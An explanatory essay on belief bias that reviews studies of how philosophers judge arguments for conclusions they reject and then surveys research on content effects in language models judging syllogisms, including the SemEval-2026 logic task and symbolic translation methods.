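Students may also avoid biased grading by hiding their views. Al-Gharbi notes that many conservative students censor themselves in class and in assignments because they expect to be punished. If the students with the most unwelcome opinions defend safer ones in their essays, their grades will look fair even if their teachers would have marked down the essays they wanted to write. A study could avoid this problem by assigning each student's thesis at random. Giving the same academics the same essays, first as coursework and then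 as journal submissions, would show whether they judge arguments differently as teachers than as reviewers.

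## How trained philosophers rate arguments for conclusions they reject

Philosophers ought to be unusually good at judging an argument apart from its conclusion. They learn as students to separate validity from truth, and later grade other students on it. Most of the evidence on whether they are comes from arguments about God, a subject on which many of them hold firm and opposing views.

### A survey of arguments about God

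Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt published a survey in 2016 in which 802 people, mostly philosophers, rated eight arguments for theism and eight against it. Theists gave the arguments for God the highest ratings, atheists gave them the lowest, and agnostics came in between. The order was reversed for the arguments against God, except that theists and atheists gave almost the same rating to the argument from evil, that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering.

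The overall pattern would appear even if nobody were biased, because arguments can cause beliefs. Evolving Thoughts' *doxastic biases and arguments for religion and other things* pointed out, when De Cruz released early results, that people who found many of the arguments for God strong would not be atheists. Suppose 200 philosophers judge an argument for God without regard to its conclusion, and half of them find it strong. If 70 of those 100 and 30 of the other 100 become theists, and the rest become atheists, then 70% of theists but only 30% of atheists will call the argument strong.

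The argument from evil doesn't fit either explanation well. A bias against unwelcome conclusions should have lowered theists' ratings of it. If the argument had turned many people into atheists, atheists should have rated it higher than theists did. Perhaps theists hear it so often that they regard it as a serious problem, but one they can answer.

In *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?*, Tobia points out another weakness of the survey. Respondents saw only the name of each argument, such as "the argument from beauty". A theist might remember a better version than an atheist does, in which case the two were rating different arguments.

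### Tobia's mirrored arguments

Tobia dealt with the problem of names by giving everyone the full text of two arguments with the same structure and opposite conclusions. He started from the modal ontological argument, which the philosopher Alvin Plantinga published in 1974. "Modal" means it concerns what is possible or necessary. The two versions share their first two lines.

| Line | Argument for God | Argument against God |
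|---|---|---|
| 1. Assumption | Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. | The same |
| 2. Definition | A maximally great being is one that necessarily exists and is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. | The same |
| 3. Premise | Possibly, there is a maximally great being. | Possibly, there is no maximally great being. |
| 4. From 1, 2 and 3 | Necessarily, there is a maximally great being. | Necessarily, there is no maximally great being. |
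| 5. Conclusion | There is a maximally great being. | There is no maximally great being. |

Philosophers often explain such arguments in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A maximally great being would have to exist in every possible world. So if any world has such a being, they all do, including ours, and if any world lacks one, none of them has one.

In June 2013, Tobia recruited participants through the Prosblogion, a blog widely read by philosophers of religion and theologians. The 64 who completed the survey had all studied philosophy or theology, and over 70% had at least a master's degree in one of those fields. They read both arguments in random order. For each, they said whether the conclusion followed logically from the lines above it, and rated the argument's strength from 1 to 10. Tobia then subtracted each person's strength rating of the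 argument against God from their rating of the argument for God.

| Group | Share of sample | Gap between the two arguments in "valid" answers | Average difference in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theists | 68% | 23 points (88% for, 65% against) | +2.43 |
| Agnostics | 16% | 10 points | +0.43 |
| Atheists | 16% | 10 points | −1.20 |

The differences in strength remained when Tobia controlled for participants' education and specialism. Specialists in philosophy of religion or theology were no more even-handed than the other participants.

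Theists and atheists differed by 3.63 points on a measure that combines two ratings, or about 1.8 points per argument. That is 20% of the scale, slightly less than the 24% among ordinary Americans rating political arguments in the experiment by Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues. If both figures measured bias, philosophical training would seem to reduce it very little.

The figures for atheists and agnostics are unreliable, however, because each group had only about ten people. A gap of 10 percentage points is therefore one person. With ten atheists, the average of −1.20 has a margin of error of about 1.7, so atheists in general might have no preference between the arguments. The agnostic average of 0.43 may come from even fewer people. If participants could give only whole numbers, seven of them could have produced that average, but ten could not. Tobia adds that the agnostics' even ratings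 are hard to interpret, because they may have analysed the arguments dispassionately, or their agnosticism may have pulled their ratings towards the middle.

When Tobia analyzed the two arguments separately, religious belief clearly affected ratings of the argument for God but not ratings of the argument against. Theists may still have judged the atheist argument unfairly, since a comparison with ten atheists could easily miss a moderate effect. The sample provides some evidence about theists who read a philosophy of religion blog, and much less about anyone else.

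Tobia couldn't assign people their religious beliefs, so his design also couldn't separate cause from effect. Some of the theists in his study may have become theists partly because they found Plantinga's argument strong. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) describes both Tobia's result and the one she published with De Smedt as correlations.

### Why the strength ratings may be reasonable

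Tobia's comparison requires the two arguments, which differ only in the third line, to be equally good. The philosopher Robert Adams (1988) considered a possible justification for that line, the rule that we should presume a claim to be possible until somebody proves it impossible. The rule supports both versions of the line equally, but nobody can consistently accept both, because each rules out the other given the first two lines.

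Those two lines also make each premise exactly as likely as the conclusion it supports. If a maximally great being exists, then one is possible, and according to the argument, if one is possible, then it exists. So a theist who is 90% sure that such a being exists must give the theistic premise a probability of 90% and the atheistic premise 10%. An atheist who is 90% sure that none exists must do the opposite. If participants took "strength" to mean how likely the argument was to be sound, theists and atheists should have disagreed and agnostics should have rated the arguments about equally, and Tobia's results fit that pattern.

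Tobia has some sympathy for the suggestion that people were drawing on their prior beliefs. His main objection is that he had asked about a particular argument, not whether God exists. Someone who accepts consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, may have been impressed by one argument for it, but that is no reason to think better of a different argument for the same view.

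This is a good reply when people can assess an argument's premises separately from its conclusion. But it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether a maximally great being is possible without drawing on their view of whether one exists. Participants could have avoided this problem by rating how well the premise supported the conclusion, in which case both arguments would have deserved the same rating. Tobia left "strength" undefined to capture a broad sense of quality, so we can't tell whether participants did this.

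Durieux (2020), in *The asymmetry in Tobia's modal arguments*, suggests a more specific reason for the disagreement. Some theists believe that even logic and mathematics depend on God, so they think a world with nothing in it is impossible. Some atheists think logic and mathematics would hold even in an empty world, so they think such a world is possible, and it would contain no God. Each side would then be right to find its own premise more plausible, given what it believes about logic and mathematics.

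Durieux's explanation may be correct for some participants, but nobody asked them about empty worlds. Even if they held these views, a theist might believe that mathematics depends on God only because she already believes in God, in which case her rating would still depend on her view of the conclusion. Philosophers also disagree about whether there is reason to favour either premise. Schmid argues in *Symmetry's revenge* that James Henry Collin's recent attempt to favour the theistic premise fails because the same considerations count equally against it.

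Tobia argues that even if one of the arguments really is better, the participants who failed to notice let their beliefs interfere, so at least one group is still biased. This works only if each argument has a single correct rating for everyone, but people who start with different opinions about God can rationally disagree about how likely each argument is to be sound.

### Why the validity ratings are harder to excuse

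None of this helps explain the answers about validity. Whether someone thinks God is possible has no bearing on whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and Durieux agrees that the two arguments are equally valid. Yet the theists accepted one as valid more often than the other.

Tobia's percentages fit 38 of 43 theists calling the argument for God valid and 28 calling the argument against valid, so at least ten must have called only the argument for God valid. He tested the gap as if two separate groups had answered, although the same theists judged both arguments. A test for paired answers gives a similar result. Even if the answers were split in the way least favourable to his finding, with 15 theists calling only the argument for God valid and 5 calling only the argument against valid, chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time.

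The theists' 88% and 65% are also close to what Dube, Rotello and Heit found among people with no special training, which was 86% for valid syllogisms with believable conclusions and 68% for valid syllogisms with unbelievable ones.

Durieux suspects that some participants confused validity with soundness, particularly theologians, who may have had less training in logic. *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* offers some support for the idea that experts can make this mistake. It hypothesizes that training in logic doesn't protect people when the instructions leave it unclear whether they should judge truth or logical necessity. But Tobia's question defined "valid". If a grader confuses the two anyway, she will still take marks off for correct logic when she rejects the student's premises.

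A better excuse is that the atheistic argument is harder to follow. In the theistic version, line 4 comes almost directly from line 1, since the premise is already that something necessary is possible. The atheistic version requires reasoning by contradiction. If some world did contain a maximally great being, then by line 1 every world would contain one, including the world that has none according to the premise. A theist who missed this step would call the argument invalid without being biased. Theists who knew Plantinga's argument may also have remembered that philosophers generally accept its logic, and had nothing similar to recall about the atheistic version.

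If difficulty or familiarity fully explained the result, atheists should also have accepted the theistic argument more often, but Tobia had only about ten atheists, too few to test this. He also used no invalid arguments, so there is no false alarm rate, and we can't tell whether an unwelcome conclusion made the theists worse at recognising valid reasoning or merely stricter. Their answers about validity are still the best direct evidence that philosophers and theologians show belief bias, but they come from a few dozen people judging one pair of arguments.

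### What philosophers say they would do with political papers

A survey about political disagreement provides a different kind of evidence, from a much larger group. *Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy* (Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020) reports responses from 794 people surveyed in the summer of 2018 through PHILOS-L, an international mailing list for philosophers. About 75% leaned left, 14% leaned right and 11% were moderates. Respondents said how often a political perspective would count against a piece of work when they were assessing it. The table gives the share who answered "occasionally" or more often about the other side.

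| Decision | Left-leaning philosophers, about the right | Right-leaning philosophers, about the left |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 32% | 20% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 42% | 23% |
| Inviting a speaker | 38% | 12% |
| Choosing between equally qualified job candidates | 56% | 46% |

The questions about papers and grants are the closest to grading because they concern the views in the work, not the author's politics. The answers are surprisingly frank, given that about half of the respondents said discriminating against either side was not at all justified. But only 113 respondents leaned right, so 20% of them is at most 23 people.

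Some respondents defended the practice. One said they would be inclined to review a right-leaning paper negatively because the political right "get things *wrong*", and that this was a matter of objective truth. Others compared conservative positions to creationism in biology. Strong evidence against a paper's conclusion can be a reasonable ground for doubting its premises, but these respondents described their attitude to a whole side of politics before reading any particular paper. Other respondents said arguments mattered more than politics in their field.

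The survey is limited evidence about grading because it recorded what respondents said they were willing to do, and none of them read or marked a paper for it. An answer of "occasionally" could mean rejecting good work or taking off half a mark once in ten years. Some respondents will have hidden a bias or been unaware of it, and others may have admitted to being "negatively influenced" when they meant only that they expected to find the arguments weak. Peters and colleagues also did not distinguish between mild and extreme views in these questions. One respondent explained that refusing to invite a far-right speaker did not show how they would treat someone from the centre right. Only about 7% of the mailing list was in the final sample, and people with strong feelings about politics in philosophy may have been more likely to answer.

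The respondents also reported that they were more often reluctant to defend their own arguments when these led to right-leaning conclusions. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time), the average was 2.61 for right-leaning conclusions and 1.94 for left-leaning ones. The respondents' own politics made almost no difference to their reluctance. If philosophers hold such arguments back, as some conservative students do, a study of submitted papers will underestimate the effect of an unpopular conclusion.

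Peters and colleagues argue that philosophers need critics with different politics to catch their mistakes. They cite an experiment by Gampa and colleagues in which liberals were better at spotting flawed arguments for conservative beliefs, and conservatives were better at spotting flawed arguments for liberal ones. Each group may simply have been stricter with the other side's arguments, since a judge who rejects more arguments will also reject more bad ones. Either way, a panel with members from both sides would balance out some of the bias. But if the survey reflects the profession, 42% of randomly chosen panels of three would consist entirely of left-leaning philosophers.

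### Does expertise protect judgment?

Philosophers sometimes argue that their training protects them from errors that psychologists find in other people. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They studied moral judgments about short cases, varying the order and wording of the cases.

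In one case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody flips a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a hiker in front of it. Among all participants, 24% of those who read about the switch first judged flipping it and pushing the hiker to be morally equivalent, compared with 45% of those who read about it second. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

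The wording of a problem had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a riskier one that might save all of them or none. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman described the results as deaths, 79% of philosophers preferred the risky programme, but only 32% did when they described the same results as lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

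Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection or greater expertise would reduce the effects of order and wording. They told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who knew the cases well, claimed expertise in them or said they already had stable opinions were no less affected. Among ethics specialists, the share who judged the two boxcar cases equivalent varied from 26% to 56% depending on the order, compared with 42% to 52% among other philosophers. This difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that specialising helps.

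Later work has found at most a small advantage. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe an experiment on five kinds of framing, with a plan they had registered in advance. Overall, the framing effect was somewhat smaller for moral philosophers than for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. The philosophers seemed to do better in a case about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople's agreement depended on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, while philosophers' agreement did not clearly depend on this. In reply to a reader, the researchers acknowledged that correcting for the number of comparisons would make the effect in this case non-significant.

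The effects of order and wording differ from belief bias in that people may not notice that the order of two cases has influenced them, whereas a trained reader can see an argument's conclusion and try to set it aside. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say their results leave open whether philosophers' judgments in formal logic are equally vulnerable. The experiments do undermine the general assumption that a philosopher's training, familiarity with a problem or willingness to reflect will remove a bias.

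Philosophers have some relevant skills. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and another in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* (Daily Nous, 2022) describes a study by Fisher, Engelhardt and Herbelot in which professional philosophers used conceptual information better than laypeople. How much of this comes from training is unclear. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also mention a 40-hour course in formal logic that did not improve undergraduates' performance on a well-known reasoning puzzle.

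People who reason well are not always even-handed. Stanovich and West's more able participants relied less on their beliefs. But if philosophers resemble the more analytic people in the 2018 reanalysis of syllogism experiments, they will still miss more flaws in arguments for conclusions they accept than in arguments for conclusions they reject.

Bernáth and Tőzsér (2021), in *The biased nature of philosophical beliefs in the light of peer disagreement*, present an argument that would apply to every disputed topic in philosophy. The leading experts on a question have much the same evidence and ability, so their continued disagreement must come from something unrelated to the truth, such as wanting a view to be correct. Bernáth and Tőzsér cannot find a false premise, but they do not accept the conclusion, partly because experts would disagree about this argument too. Even if philosophers'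 beliefs are biased in this way, their grading need not be, since a philosopher could hold a view because of her upbringing and still give a fair mark to a good argument against it.

Only experiments can settle how often philosophers grade arguments by their conclusions, and nobody appears to have published a replication of Tobia's work. Nor does anyone seem to have run a similar test on another philosophical question, such as free will, consciousness or the existence of ordinary objects. Tobia writes that consequentialists should be able to recognise bad arguments for consequentialism, and their opponents should be able to recognise good ones, but it is still unknown whether they can.

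## How language models judge validity

A language model can judge thousands of syllogisms in a day, so researchers can measure its belief bias far more precisely than an individual person's. They usually call the bias a content effect, meaning any influence of subject matter on a judgment of logical form. The effect was about as large in models from 2022 and 2023 as in people, but it has almost disappeared in several models from 2025, at least on syllogisms.

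### The first broad demonstration

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (preprint 2022, journal version 2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and language models the same three kinds of problem. They wrote new problems, which could not have been in the models' training data. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

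The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". The first ending is true, but only the second follows from the premise. People and models mostly chose correctly, and content had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

Syllogisms were harder. For example, if all students read and some people who read also write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might not be students. People often accept this argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept one of the same form which concludes that some students are professors. In the experiment, people and all the models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. Their main mistake was to call an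 invalid argument valid because its conclusion was believable.

The last task came from the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule you must turn over the D and the 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break it. Many people choose the D and the 3 instead. People find the problem much easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show a beer, a soda and the ages 25 and 16. Most of the models also did clearly better with realistic rules. They generally beat the human participants, who as a group did no better than chance.

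Individual problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that content effects may come from ordinary learning on natural text, without requiring a special mechanism for each task.

### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, introduced a formula for the size of the effect. They built 1,280 syllogisms from sets of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines, and tested ten open models on 30% of them. Writing A for a model's accuracy on one kind of argument:

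content effect = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

A value of 0 means plausibility makes no difference on average, and 1 means it completely determines the answers. The table gives results for two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model either answered at once or wrote out its reasoning first.

| Arguments | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, after reasoning | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, after reasoning |
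|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

For Qwen2.5-32B answering at once, the calculation is:

½ [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = ½ (0.391 + 0.305) = 0.348

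The published 0.014 for Qwen3-14B is slightly too low, since the four accuracies above it give 0.018, but either figure is close to zero.

This formula gives the same number as the "effect of belief" in the human experiments, because accepting an invalid argument means getting it wrong. The students tested in 1983 would score 0.65, and the people tested by Dube, Rotello and Heit would score about 0.24. Qwen2.5-32B falls between them when it answers immediately, although the syllogisms were different.

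The accuracies, unlike the formula, show whether a model gets worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. When Qwen3-14B answered immediately, it accepted 97% of valid arguments and 9% of invalid ones if the conclusions were plausible, a d′ of about 3.3. If the conclusions were implausible, it accepted 61% of valid arguments and 3% of invalid ones, a d′ of about 2.2. The model was therefore stricter about arguments with implausible conclusions and worse at telling which of them were valid. People tend to be better at this when they doubt the conclusion, if there is any difference.

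The premises may explain part of this, because every valid argument for a false conclusion in this collection has an obviously false premise, such as "All canines are cats". Stephens and colleagues avoided this problem by using nonsense words.

Written reasoning reduced the content effect significantly across the ten models, but it helps some small models less. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They scored each model by multiplying its accuracy by one minus its content effect. Written reasoning raised the average score only from 58 to 72 out of 100, and the score of the weakest model, Mistral-7B, from 30 to 34. A model's written steps can lead it to the answer that already looked plausible.

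### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked inside the models for the cause of the effect. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. They recorded the activations at the last point before the model answered "valid" or "invalid". They averaged the activations for the arguments the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction that leads from "invalid" to "valid".

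They then had the model judge single statements, such as "Some dogs are cats", as true or false. They found the plausibility direction, which points from "false" to "true", in the same way. In both cases they sorted the examples by the model's answers, right or wrong, because they wanted to know how the model represents its own judgment.

To test whether these directions control the model's answers, researchers added the validity direction to its activations when it was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when it was going to answer "valid". This reversed nearly every answer when done in the later layers, but almost none when done in the early layers. The plausibility direction had the same effect on judgments of truth.

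The directions for validity and plausibility were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models. On this measure, 1 means two directions are identical, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite. Any two yes-or-no questions might produce some overlap, so the researchers also compared validity with two unrelated judgments: whether a request is harmful, and which of two terms is the broader category. Those similarities were all between −0.17 and 0.13.

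A simplified case shows why this overlap would cause bias. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, which average (0, 0) when the model answers "invalid" and (3, 4) when it answers "valid". The validity direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4). Suppose the plausibility direction is (5, 0), which has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the validity direction. Adding (5, 0) to a typical "invalid" state moves it 60% of the way to a typical "valid" state, measured along the validity direction. If the model switches its answer at the halfway point, the added plausibility alone will make it judge an invalid argument valid.

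Bertolazzi and colleagues found that adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in real models reversed many judgments of validity in some of the later layers, and that doing the same with the validity direction reversed judgments of truth. This is roughly what one would expect from two such similar directions, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem.

A comparison between models provides more independent evidence. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the researchers found that the content effect was about 0.06 higher when similarity was 0.1 higher. The effect was also 0.19 higher when models answered immediately instead of reasoning first, regardless of similarity.

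Their account doesn't easily explain that second result. Written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect, but the models' internal representations of validity and plausibility were just as similar afterwards. Perhaps a model that has just written "so the conclusion follows" takes its answer from that sentence, so the overlap has little effect. The researchers measured activations only at the final answer, so they can't say what happens while the model is reasoning.

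They also built a debiasing vector by averaging the activations over all the validity problems and subtracting the average over all the true-or-false problems. The difference should capture whatever is specific to judging validity. Adding 1.5 times this vector reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B, without the models writing out any reasoning. They chose the best layer after seeing the results for every layer, so these reductions are probably overstated.

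In Qwen2.5-32B, the vector removed about four fifths of the content effect but raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they were more evenly split between plausible and implausible conclusions. A low content effect is therefore not enough to show that a model judges validity well, since random guessing would also produce a content effect of about 0. Qwen3-14B's accuracy appears to have risen far more, from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the second figure is identical to its published accuracy after written reasoning and may be a copying error.

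Maraia and colleagues got larger gains by training small networks to convert a model's activations for an argument about flowers and water into the activations it would have for the same argument about X and Y. This raised the average score of their six models from 58 to 97. But they used the correct answers to train these networks, so some of the gain may come from extra training in logic rather than from ignoring the content.

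Nobody has shown why validity and plausibility overlap in language models. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the training text is the cause. Most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises, so the text contains few valid arguments for false conclusions, which could help a model learn to distinguish validity from plausibility.

### A comparison of 14 models

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models available in late 2025. It measured bias as a model's accuracy when logic and believability agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. The average bias was 10.8 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had the largest, at 46.9 points. Four models were under 2 points: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the Chinese model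 GLM-4.6. Two others had negative scores, meaning they were more accurate when logic and believability conflicted.

The larger figures are misleading because of how the researchers sorted the arguments. Half of their 160 syllogisms used nonsense words, as in "All blargs are zimons", and they counted all of these conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply 18 valid and 20 invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but 58 valid and 64 invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Someone who answered "invalid" every time would be right on 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and believability agree and on 20 of the 78 where they conflict, a gap of 52 percentage points that would be measured as bias even though they ignored the conclusions.

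The published figures allow an estimate of how much of each model's score arises this way. The last column of the table gives the bias that a judge would show if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at the same rates as the model but ignored their content.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Published bias | Bias expected with no content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | +46.9 | about +43 |
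| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | +31.6 | about +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | +28.0 | about +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | +0.9 | about +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | −13.7 | about −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B called nearly every argument invalid, which accounts for most of its score of 46.9 points. Qwen3-Next Thinking shows no sign of a content effect. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many arguments of every kind. This made its score negative and hid what looks like an ordinary bias of about 11 points towards believable conclusions. The average score of 10.8 is therefore a poor estimate of belief bias in these models.

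The result for the best models is more trustworthy because the four with the smallest biases each judged at least 99% of the arguments correctly, which leaves too few mistakes for content to have influenced many of their answers. A model does not need to be large to reach this level, since GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion parameters, did better than Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

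In 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, included a task on separating logic from content. In the simplest of its four parts, systems had to classify English syllogisms as valid or invalid. Another part added irrelevant premises, which the systems had to identify and ignore. The other two parts repeated these problems in 12 languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, but the organisers supplied training examples only in English.

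The task used wordier syllogisms than the psychologists did. In one, the premises are that not all canines are "aquatic creatures known as fish" and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes a set of 960 such arguments, divided almost equally between the four combinations of validity and plausibility. This split avoids the problem with the nonsense words in the 14-model comparison.

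The organisers ranked the systems in the simplest part by a combined score, with accuracy and content effect both in percentage points:

combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A perfect system scores 100, and any content effect lowers the score.

The competition's "content effect" differs from Bertolazzi and colleagues'. It averages four gaps in accuracy, ignoring their signs. Two of the gaps are between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity, which is what belief bias would produce. The other two are between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility, and they measure a general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid". One of the systems that Akinfaderin and Diallo tested got about 98% of invalid arguments right but only about 52% of valid ones, and plausibility barely changed either figure. The competition's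 measure gives this system a content effect of 26, while Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula gives about −0.02.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, found another fault. Because the measure ignores signs, random mistakes can't cancel out, so even an unbiased system will appear to have a content effect. If a system has the same accuracy a on all four kinds of argument, and there are N arguments of each kind, the effect it should show by chance is approximately:

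200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

The test for the simplest part had 191 arguments, or about 48 of each kind. With so few, an unbiased system with 98% accuracy should show a content effect of about 2.3 points by chance, which would reduce its combined score to about 45. A single mistake by an otherwise perfect system lowers its accuracy on one kind of argument by about 2.1 points. This creates two gaps of that size and a content effect of about 1, which reduces the combined score from 100 to 58.

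Kartáč and colleagues simulated unbiased systems and compared them with the real entries. Only four entries had a content effect too large to be explained by chance. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which of the other systems were less biased, and a small improvement in the measure may not reflect any reduction in bias.

### Translating arguments into symbols

Several teams removed the content before judging the logic. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with letters in place of the terms, so that "Any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline" might become "All C are B". An ordinary program then compared the pattern with a list of the 24 valid forms of syllogism. This method got every English argument right and showed no content effect. It also got every argument right in the 12-language version,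 once the model had translated words such as "all" and "some" into English. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a similar method and also got every English argument right.

Gemini 3 Flash did well in English without the help. When Muhamad and colleagues asked it only whether each argument was valid, its accuracy was 98.4% and its content effect was 2.1, about what the formula predicts for an unbiased system that accurate. It accepted two invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, too few to be evidence of a general tendency.

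The gain was much larger for a small model. Kartáč and colleagues evaluated their method on 500 syllogisms, using a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. When asked directly, the model had an accuracy of 84% and a content effect of 14.7, while chance would produce only about 4. In their system, the model translated one sentence at a time into logical notation, and a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules) decided whether the argument was valid. Accuracy rose to 96%, and the content effect fell to 2.3, close to what chance would produce. Of the 21 remaining errors, ten came from wrong answers in the competition's key, and the researchers clearly attributed only two to their system.

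When the same model judged the finished formulas in place of the prover, its accuracy fell to 79% and the content effect rose to 20. The formulas keep the original words in labels such as "electronicdevice", so the model could still identify what the argument was about. Rewriting an argument in symbols doesn't by itself stop a model from reacting to the argument's subject.

Removing the content during training may also reduce belief bias. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real things. The model reached 96.3% accuracy, and its content effect was 2.2, again no more than chance would produce.

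The weak point of the symbolic method is the translation. In Akinfaderin and Diallo's tests, a logic solver that relied on a language model to identify each argument's structure got only about half the valid arguments right. One premise was that there are no humans that are not made of glass, meaning that all humans are made of glass, but the model recorded it as "no humans are made of glass". The solver then correctly reported that the conclusion didn't follow from the mistranslated premise. Mistakes like this nearly always count against valid arguments, because a mistranslation usually breaks a proof and seldom creates one.

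Akinfaderin and Diallo got better results when they used the solver only to settle close votes among five language-model judges. The solver wrongly overruled the majority 11 times, always by rejecting a valid argument, and eight of those arguments had unbelievable content. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a content effect could survive in a symbolic system because a model may be more likely to mistranslate an absurd premise for the solver.

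These studies do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. The newest commercial model they test is Gemini 3 Flash, and most of the others are small open models, which researchers prefer because they can inspect the activations. Since Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS-20B already make almost no mistakes on syllogisms, the leading models are unlikely to show a large content effect there.

### From syllogisms to essays

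When written in numbered steps, the sceptic's argument about hands has the form "if A then B; not B; therefore not A". *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models trained to reason at length, and they were nearly perfect on this form and on other arguments where formal logic and common sense agree. If such a model says that the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow, a teacher using it to grade philosophy should suspect that the model made a mistake or that the question was badly worded before doubting the argument.

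Essays are harder to judge than syllogisms because they leave premises out. Suppose a student argues that buying luxuries is wrong because the money could save a child's life. As written, the argument isn't valid. A sympathetic grader might add the premise that it is wrong to spend money on a luxury when it could save a life. A hostile grader might add that it is wrong to spend money on anything when it could do more good elsewhere, which would also rule out buying a birthday present. A model could correctly judge both versions valid and still mark the essay down because bias against the conclusion led it to add the less believable premise. Syllogism experiments wouldn't detect this because the experimenters supply all the premises.

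Adding a suitable premise can make any argument valid, so validity accounts for little of an essay's grade. Models may judge premises and strength of support quite differently from how they judge logical form, particularly if the instructions ask for one overall mark and don't tell them to disregard the conclusion.

Models that are good at formal logic can also be too literal. Ozeki and colleagues tested inferences on which formal logic and ordinary judgment differ. If a host says "You may have cake or fruit", most people infer that they may have cake, although standard formal systems don't allow this inference. Those systems do allow the step from "You are obliged to tell the truth" to "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", which most people reject. On inferences like these, the reasoning models agreed with ordinary judgment much less often, and models without special training in reasoning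 sometimes did better when told to think step by step. Telling the reasoning models to use common sense helped only partly. A grader with this habit could penalise an essay for a reasonable step, whatever its conclusion.

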